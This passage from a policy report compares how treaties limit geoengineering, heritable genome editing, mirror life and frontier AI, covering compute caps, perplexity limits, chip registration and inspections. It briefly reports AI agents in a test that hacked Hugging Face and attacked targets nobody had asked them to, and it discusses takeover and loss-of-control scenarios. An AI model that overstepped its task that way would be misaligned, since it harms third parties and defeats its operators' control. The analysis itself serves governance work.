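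The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* records little follow-up to the 2010 decision. In 2012 the parties noted that the world had no effective mechanism for controlling geoengineering and no common view of where to put one. They asked governments to report what they had done about the 2010 decision, and two rounds of requests brought replies from Estonia, Britain, France, Canada and Bolivia. In 2016 the parties noted that very few governments had responded, according to InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*.

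The parties used firmer language in November 2024. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024), they reaffirmed the earlier decisions and urged one another to ensure that those decisions are implemented. Legally, they were urging each other to carry out an invitation, though ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, treats this as a reaffirmed moratorium. The Convention's draft for the October 2026 conference in Yerevan, Armenia, reaffirmed the 2010 text again. The following conference is in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

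The rule applies "until" its conditions are met, but the parties set no date for deciding whether they have been met and appointed nobody to decide. A government that wanted to begin spraying could declare the science adequate, and its opponents could keep calling the same science inadequate indefinitely.

### A non-use agreement or governed research

In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed a much firmer rule, an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would refuse to deploy the technology, fund its development, grant patents on it or allow outdoor experiments. They would also oppose its adoption as a policy option in international bodies. Supporters argue that no system could govern its global use fairly, and that the prospect of using it would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

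Others want a moratorium on use but not on research. Estrada and colleagues list the Climate Overshoot Commission (a group of former leaders and officials) and the European Union's scientific advisers among those who take this middle position. Supporters argue that governments may one day have to choose between dangerous warming and a risky remedy, and will choose badly if they know little about the remedy. The Royal Society takes no position on whether research should continue, but warns that models cannot yet reliably predict regional effects. For example, spraying in only one hemisphere could shift tropical rainfall.

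The dispute is partly about whether research makes deployment more likely. If it does, a ban on deployment alone would let researchers, companies and funders develop an interest in ending the ban. If it does not, banning experiments would make it impossible to establish the adequate scientific basis that the 2010 decision requires. Neither side has much evidence about how research would affect policy.

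Neither side has won over governments either. In 2024 Switzerland proposed that the UN Environment Assembly set up an expert group on solar geoengineering, but withdrew the proposal when countries could not agree. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) still found no international governance framework. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes the subject as moving from taboo to broader inquiry, and Britain has become one of the leading funders of research.

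### National bans on heritable editing

Heritable genome editing has stronger rules, but they are mostly national. In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and no country expressly permitted it. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on medicine and human rights, bans genetic changes intended to pass to descendants. It binds about thirty countries, but Britain and Germany have not joined.

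Some bans are less durable than they look. In December 2015 the US Congress barred regulators from considering applications for trials of heritable genome editing, but it did so in a clause of a yearly spending law, so the ban lapses unless Congress renews it. South Africa included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 research ethics guidelines and withdrew it in 2025, after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a national dialogue in October 2026 on whether the country should ever allow such editing.

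He Jiankui, the scientist who created the gene-edited twins born in 2018, went to prison in China. Other governments learned of the experiment only after the twins were born. Discovering a breach after the fact would be far too late for a rule against an organism that spreads by itself, but an edited gene passes only from parent to child. A secret clinic would wrong the children it produced without putting the whole population at risk, so a rule on heritable editing can survive an occasional breach.

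The technical barriers to editing human embryos are falling. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports on embryo research using base editing, a newer technique that is often superior to earlier ones. There may also be demand for embryo editing, because patients whose genetic diseases have been treated by editing can still pass the harmful mutation to their children, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out. But many couples can already avoid this by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one, which weakens the medical case for taking the risk of editing.

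### When a moratorium runs out

Scientists have twice proposed a time-limited moratorium on heritable human genome editing. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries suggested that governments bar all clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. In May 2025, three international gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year ban. Governments have not adopted either proposal in a treaty. If they had agreed to the second immediately, it would expire in 2035, and they would have to decide by then whether to extend it.

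A deadline of this kind forces governments to consider new evidence, unlike the biodiversity convention's "until", which sets no date. It also gives companies a date to prepare for, and those with investors would lobby hard as it approached. American start-ups such as Preventive began raising money for embryo editing in 2025.

The outcome of a moratorium could depend on what happens if governments fail to agree. One government can end a moratorium that requires unanimous renewal, or indefinitely prolong one that requires unanimous repeal. Suppose 60 states have a moratorium on editing embryos, and 45 want to allow it for a single fatal disease while 15 object. A unanimous renewal rule would leave clinics free to edit embryos for any purpose, while a unanimous repeal rule would keep the ban even for that disease. If two-thirds of the parties could approve individual uses, the 45 could permit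 the one treatment and leave everything else prohibited.

The 2019 proposal would instead let each country decide for itself on a particular use after the fixed period. The country would first have to announce its intention, consult other countries for perhaps two years, assess the use openly and establish that its own society broadly agreed. This respects national differences, but a country that followed these steps only as a formality could still become a destination for patients from everywhere else. Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want credible international oversight and enforceable rules before clinical use begins, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

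New science may also undermine the reasons for a ban on germline editing. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026) reports an argument by the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan that emerging ways of reversing an edit challenge the long-standing prohibition. A reliable reversal would answer the worry about burdening all later generations. It would help the first child less, because that child would have lived with any mistake since before birth. Governments could best deal with such claims by agreeing at the start of a moratorium what evidence would justify ending it, before anyone had a treatment to sell.

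### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed building blocks for proteins and right-handed ones for DNA, while a mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria, could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to recognise mirror-image ones. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. It could therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with no known way to remove it. It might have trouble finding food because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but some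 nutrients have no handedness.

The warning carried weight partly because some of its signatories had been interested in building mirror cells. The signatories recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders not support attempts to create them. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community has since taken up the issue. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium in 2025.

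Governments have moved more slowly. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published in November by the research organisation RAND, still describes policy discussions as emerging. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid a mirror organism made as a weapon, but not one made for research. Experts advising the Convention on Biological Diversity put artificial cells among five priority topics in synthetic biology, according to the Third World Network. The convention's parties adopted a decision on synthetic biology in Yerevan (Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026), but it is a general work programme and falls far short of a ban.

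Glickstein's guide estimates that scientists might be able to make mirror life in 10 to 30 years. A ban would be easiest to agree on now, while no company sells a mirror organism and no army relies on one. Governments likewise banned mining in Antarctica before any mine had opened. A ban on mirror life would also sacrifice few benefits, because the most promising uses, such as longer-lasting drugs, need mirror molecules, not living mirror cells.

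It is difficult to decide which steps towards mirror life a treaty should ban. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds broad agreement against creating the organisms but reports that preventing them is harder than it sounds. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, could make useful drugs cheaper to produce but would also bring a mirror cell closer. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict the research. A treaty that banned only the finished organism would let laboratories lawfully complete every step but the last, while a ban on every step would stop medical work whose danger is uncertain.

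A ban on creating a mirror organism could have no end date, while governments could review the list of restricted steps every few years and change it by vote, as they do with the ozone schedules. Inspectors could look for large supplies of mirror-image building blocks, which a laboratory would have to buy or synthesise to make such an organism. But these building blocks also have legitimate uses and may become cheaper.

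### Promises to continue and promises to abstain

A ban on mirror life fails if any party breaks its promise to abstain, whereas a large solar geoengineering programme would fail only if every country able to continue the cooling stopped. Suppose five countries could each run the whole programme alone, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise to continue it over some period. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one continues is 99.999 per cent (1 − 0.1⁵). If the same five countries promise never to make a mirror organism, and each is equally likely to keep that promise, the chance that all of them abstain is 59 per cent (0.9⁵). With 20 countries, it falls to 12 per cent.

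Parker and Irvine use similar reasoning when they argue that no country can end solar geoengineering alone if several can maintain it. This reasoning is weak because it assumes that each country's risk of stopping is independent of the others'. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a war or economic collapse that stops all five countries at once, the programme's chance of surviving falls to about 95 per cent, and adding more countries would not raise it.

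The temptations to break the rules also differ. A government that stopped a large cooling programme would harm its own people within a few years, so later governments would have good reason to continue it. They would have less reason to keep cutting emissions while the programme hid the warming, yet how long the cooling had to last would depend on those cuts. Nobody would gain from releasing a mirror bacterium, which would threaten its makers as well. A breach would more likely come from a laboratory that sincerely believed the danger was exaggerated, and the threat of sanctions would do little to deter it.

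Withdrawal clauses would also have to differ. A year's notice, as under the Paris Agreement, would be far too short for a country that supplied much of the world's cooling. Suppose four countries each provide a quarter of 1°C. If one leaves suddenly, the loss of 0.25°C is below Parker and Irvine's threshold of 0.4°C, and the others have time to replace it. If two leave together, the loss of 0.5°C exceeds the threshold. A treaty could require departing members to phase out their share over a decade or more, or to hand over their aircraft. For mirror life, any right to leave would be dangerous, because a country could withdraw, create the organism lawfully and expose everyone else to it.

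Solar geoengineering is awkward to govern because governments now promise not to use it but would have to promise to continue once they had started. As more countries acquire suitable aircraft, the present promise becomes easier to break and a future programme would become harder to interrupt. Governments that wanted to keep the option open would need to agree on who may authorise a start, who must pay for the upkeep and how slowly the programme must end. They would need to agree before the cooling passed a few tenths of a degree, because until then they could still stop without causing abrupt warming.

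## What an international agreement on AI would limit

As of December 2026, no treaty limits how capable an AI model may become or how quickly developers may improve it. Company heads and several governments called for slower or more controlled development that year, but they have not agreed on what to measure. A limit could apply to the computing power that goes into a model, what the model can do in tests, what people use it for, or the speed of progress across the industry.

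### Diplomacy up to December 2026

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Its parties must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they address other companies' use of AI. They need not apply the convention to national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet in use. It does not cap the training of more capable models. Five signatories, including at least three Council members, must ratify the convention before it takes effect.

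Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that many researchers consider the international efforts so far insufficient, because many of these efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence but cannot set rules. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), the panel warned on 21 September 2026 that safeguards are "unravelling". That summer, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running.

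Many people in the industry had already asked for the option of slowing down, though not for an immediate slowdown. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions that countries would need to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

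Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in a 12 September essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes the idea as gaining support among company heads. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

On 21 September Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by Finland's president. It is a political declaration that the most capable models must stay under human control. Aguirre's statement attributes it to 22 countries, but the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

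President Trump told the UN the next day that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under its terms, as Basu (2026) summed them up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the companies are to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

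Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But his government had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Governments and companies made further promises in Paris on 9 November. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, refers to a "common responsibility" for safe AI. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that the participants pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. They did not set a limit on how capable a model may be.

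### Limits on training compute

Most treaty proposals would limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers call these floating-point operations, or FLOP, and write the totals as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A limit on training compute also applies before there is a model to test. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers, so governments have some chance of finding those runs.

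Some laws already use compute thresholds to decide which models need closer attention. Scholefield and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a 2023 order by President Biden, since revoked, that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds, and those in their review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵.

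The strictest recent proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), aims to stop anyone from building an AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task until they know how to do so safely. It would:

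- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴
- leave smaller runs alone
- forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites

Sixteen H100s, chips widely used for AI, cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 16 would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴. The chip limit is therefore much better at preventing a banned run than an unapproved medium-sized one.

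The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because these could produce more capable models without more compute. People could keep using existing models, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt. The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have spent several years successfully solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to act as people intend), agree on the methods that work, and have strong controls on misuse. They leave the exact conditions open.

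The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, would require audits of models above a compute threshold instead of banning them. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and the way the company is run. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

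MIRI's draft treats any larger general model as too dangerous until the draft's conditions are met, whereas the conditional treaty allows a larger model unless the institutes object. The conditional treaty could therefore permit a lot more useful development, but it depends heavily on audits that might miss a danger.

### How a compute threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, such as choosing better data or changing the model's design. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year.

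If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a cap that starts at C must fall to C / gᵗ after t years to hold capability constant. For a cap of 10²⁵ and a sixfold yearly gain, the figures are:

| Years after the agreement | Cap that holds capability constant | Compute that a run at an unchanged cap would have needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
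| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |

If the cap stayed the same, a developer could lawfully train a model in the third year that would have exceeded the limit by a factor of 216 when the parties signed.

Treaty amendments are far too slow to keep a threshold in step with efficiency gains. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 million in the eight years the Kyoto amendment took to enter into force. Even in the eight months the ozone parties needed for their 1995 adjustment, it would grow by a factor of 3.3. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal for a yearly meeting to revise the threshold, and another for regulators to revise theirs as often as "every couple of months". Efficiency would still improve by about 35 per cent in two months.

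The calculation assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate, which is doubtful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in 2024. If AI doubled the speed of efficiency research, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold, and the cap would have to fall to about 2 × 10²⁰ after three years. If efficiency instead improved threefold each year, the cap would have to fall only to 3.7 × 10²³ over the same period.

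The calculation also applies the same gain to small and large training runs, but some methods help much more at large scale (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ operations, using public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data increased training efficiency by a factor of 12 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A small developer working below a cap might therefore benefit less than the sixfold estimate implies.

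The calculation also leaves out what developers gain by giving a finished model better tools or more time to work on each problem, so capability might still rise under a falling cap. But it may overestimate efficiency gains, because it assumes that the treaty does not slow efficiency research. MIRI's draft would restrict that research directly, and a ban on large runs would make it harder to test new methods at full scale.

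Without such restrictions, MIRI's own tiers would also weaken. Its two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, and sixfold yearly gains would cover that difference in about 2.6 years. By then, a run that needs no approval could produce a model as capable as those the draft bans today. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would become less effective as AI methods advance.

There are signs that compute thresholds are already becoming less useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so Biden's reporting rule would have missed them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says people have tended to overestimate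 the compute behind these models (quoted in 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring compute, since computer clusters too small to be monitored may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the most capable ones may have used more. The disclosure also does less damage to a limit of 10²⁴, which is a hundredth of Anthropic's figure. And Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so controlling chips could slow the search for better methods even if a fixed threshold fails.

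### Limiting the pace of progress

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should slow the improvement of their models, rather than stop it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

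The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law or other rules stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

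Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

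Scher and colleagues also worry about other countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide halt, whereas Amodei would begin with the companies that are already ahead.

To limit the pace of AI progress, governments need a way to measure it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. (Models actually predict fragments of words.) A better model that gives each correct word a probability of one in six has a perplexity of 6.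 Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would commit not to train models below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Unlike a compute cap, this limit would not loosen as training became more efficient, because it applies to the model's perplexity rather than the compute used to train it.

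However, perplexity measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic warns in its response to Pachocki that a perplexity limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

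Companies could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be very capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z because it gives that letter zero probability. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

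A limit can also create a problem called overhang, which is progress that developers have made but not yet used. If efficiency improves sixfold during a year-long limit, a company that then drops the limit could use all of that improvement at once. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because a later spurt is harmful overall only if it outweighs the time gained. They would prefer to limit research into better training methods as well.

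Pachocki's proposal also doesn't specify who would decide when the milestone has been reached. The biodiversity convention's decision on geoengineering applies "until" the science is adequate, but it doesn't specify who would decide that either.

### Tests, uses and automated research

The other candidates are closer to the harm that people worry about, but most are harder to measure:

| What the treaty limits | Can others measure it? | Will it stay meaningful? | How close is it to the harm? |
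|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly well, while large runs need many special chips | Only with frequent cuts | Not very close, because capability also depends on method |
| Perplexity | Yes, with shared test text and access to the model | Until companies rely mainly on other kinds of training | Not very close |
| Results of capability tests | Partly, because results vary with the way testers ask | Until models solve the tests | Closer |
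| Banned uses | Often only after the event | Yes | Very close for deliberate harm, but accidents fall outside |
| Automated AI research | Mostly from company records | Unclear, as the work itself changes | Close if the danger is loss of control |

Capability tests check, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make such tests reliable and comprehensive. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result. Britain's AI Security Institute says that tests cannot currently certify a model as safe.

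Scholefield and colleagues also describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model's failure on a test is more informative than its success. A model that fails to answer difficult biology questions is probably no help to a would-be bioterrorist, but one that answers them correctly may not be much help either, because building a weapon takes more than knowledge. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that companies justify releasing models partly by showing what the models cannot do, and that tests able to show this are becoming scarce as models improve and fewer of them fail. A treaty limit based on test results would have the same problem.

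A ban on particular uses, often called a red line, needs little updating. For example, a rule that only people may order the use of nuclear weapons means the same thing whatever kind of AI exists. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials called on states to begin negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute. But a ban on uses works only when someone chooses the use. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents did something their operators had not asked for.

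A limit on automated research would address the feedback loop directly. Aguirre wants governments to halt recursive self-improvement altogether, while Amodei wants to keep it below full automation. Either rule requires measuring how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute among tasks.

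These figures are hard to interpret. If AI writes 90 per cent of a company's code but people choose every experiment, the share of automated research could be 90 per cent or close to zero, depending on the definition. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic when it tried to assess how much AI was speeding up research there. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published version also omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. Foreign governments would probably get less access than METR did.

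A treaty could combine several targets. A compute threshold would identify the models that need attention, tests would guide the decision about each one, and a few red lines would apply regardless of the results. This is close to the conditional treaty's approach. Combining targets makes any single loophole less serious, but gives the parties more definitions to negotiate and update.

### The case against limits, and the replies

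A slower pace would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. MIRI's draft preserves some of the benefits by letting people use existing models, but patients might still have to wait for treatments that only a better model would find.

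The value of waiting depends on the length of the delay and the number of future years considered. Suppose AI will bring one unit of benefit a year unless it causes a catastrophe at the start, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening. Over the next 50 years, building it now has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 50, or 40 units. A one-year delay leaves 49 years of benefits, so it is better than building now if it lowers the risk below about 18.4 per cent. A 20-year delay leaves only 30 years, so it is worse than building now even if it removes the risk completely.

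Over 1,000 years, building AI now gives an expected 800 years of benefits, while a 20-year delay leaves 980 years if there is no catastrophe. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe below 18.4 per cent, the same threshold as for the one-year delay earlier. Someone who gives great weight to distant generations can therefore justify a much longer halt. The calculation counts a catastrophe only as the loss of AI's benefits. Including the people it would kill would also make waiting more attractive.

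Critics also object that limits would protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its head called for a slowdown, and argues against letting the industry police itself. Amodei's essay gives this suspicion some support, since he promises developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". MIRI's draft would initially give control to a council of the United States and China, which other countries might see as a repeat of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between nuclear-weapon states and everyone else.

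One reply is that a common ceiling restrains the leaders first, because they have to stop when they reach it while their competitors can keep improving until they catch up. This answers only part of the objection, since the leaders would still have their customers, their chips and any unused discoveries. Licensing by governments, which Aguirre favours, would deal with Karpf's complaint about self-regulation, but a large company can usually afford the paperwork more easily than a small one. As for the council, Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easier to change quickly if few parties have to consent, and they expect other influential states to join. A state outside the council may reasonably doubt that its members will give up control.

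The risk is also uncertain. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. Most put it lower, and all of them were guessing about something that has never happened. Opponents can argue that governments should not give up large and fairly likely benefits to avoid a danger that nobody can measure.

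Scher and colleagues reply that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other field, such as nuclear power. This is a strong reason to act for someone who accepts the figure, but not for someone who thinks the risk is one in a million. The conditional treaty is a compromise because it halts a project only when auditors find evidence of danger. Righetti suggests agreeing on tests that would persuade sceptics, such as a controlled trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. But evidence of a loss of control might come too late for anyone to act on it.

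Even people who favour restraint doubt that countries will achieve it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats international feasibility as one of the hardest questions, but adds that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world. The supply of chips gives governments some leverage, but only while the most capable models need so many of them. A compute limit may therefore become much harder to impose if governments wait for firmer evidence or more political will. Even governments that have not decided whether to slow AI development have a reason to build the tools for it now, as the July signatories asked.

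## How an agreement on AI could be kept credible

A limit on AI would have to hold even though every party would know that secretly breaking it might bring a large and perhaps permanent advantage. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such a limit credible, but most are untested or have been tested only on a small scale. Companies' and legislatures' past promises about AI give some idea of how long such commitments last.

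### Compliance in a race

In the repeated game described earlier, a state complies if δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). Here δ is the weight it gives to the next period, k is the detection lag, and T, R and P are its payoffs from breaching alone, joint compliance and joint breach (5, 3 and 1 in the earlier example). If racing ahead alone in AI is worth 20 instead of 5, governments need to be much more patient:

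| Detection lag (periods) | Minimum δ, ordinary treaty (T = 5) | Minimum δ, AI race (T = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

An elected government with a yearly discount factor of about 0.81, as in the earlier example, would keep an ordinary treaty even if breaches took three years to discover. In the race, it would cheat unless others could discover the breach and respond within about six months.

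The threat of later punishment deters cheating only if the other parties could still punish the cheat after a successful breach. If they could not, for example because the cheat could disable its rivals' AI projects, they would have to discover the breach and stop it within the breakout time.

The chance of being stopped then matters much more than patience. Suppose a successful breach brings 20 in every later period, while a breach that others stop in time leads back to open racing, worth 1. If q is the chance that they stop it, compliance is the better choice when 3 ≥ 20(1 − q) + q, which means q must be at least 17/19, or just under 90 per cent.

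The time available to detect and respond to a breach may also shrink during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower gets most of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so once the leader stops, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and a follower that secretly restarted after two years would need only 5.7 months. If governments needed four months to respond, inspectors would have eight months to find a breach at the start of the pause but less than two months after two years.

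Closer monitoring can make up for the lost time until it costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These numbers depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, but the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would outlast both periods. In this model, freezing the number of chips would keep the agreement from reaching its time limit.

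These conditions rule out several familiar arrangements as the main safeguard. A review every five years would come far too late, as would yearly reports with no checks in between. Scientists took five years to trace the illegal CFC-11, and several generations of AI models could appear in that time. A treaty could still use sanctions, but the parties would have to agree on them in advance and be able to impose them while the breach was under way.

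### Registering chips and inspecting data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the control of AI chips into three tasks. Governments must track new chips, find existing ones, and make sure that nobody uses a known chip for a forbidden purpose.

New chips are the easiest to register because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

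Existing chips are harder to track. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, whereas governments could also demand sales records and question suppliers. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to be the first part of the system to fail as dangerous models come to need less computing power, because a small site looks much like any other building. The eight treaty proposals they compared focused more on monitoring known chips than on finding undeclared ones.

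Inspectors could start visiting data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though on-site inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous coverage. The strictest audits, which combine short-notice visits with constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

Staffing could be a problem too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would have to train its staff, and the companies would then want to hire them.

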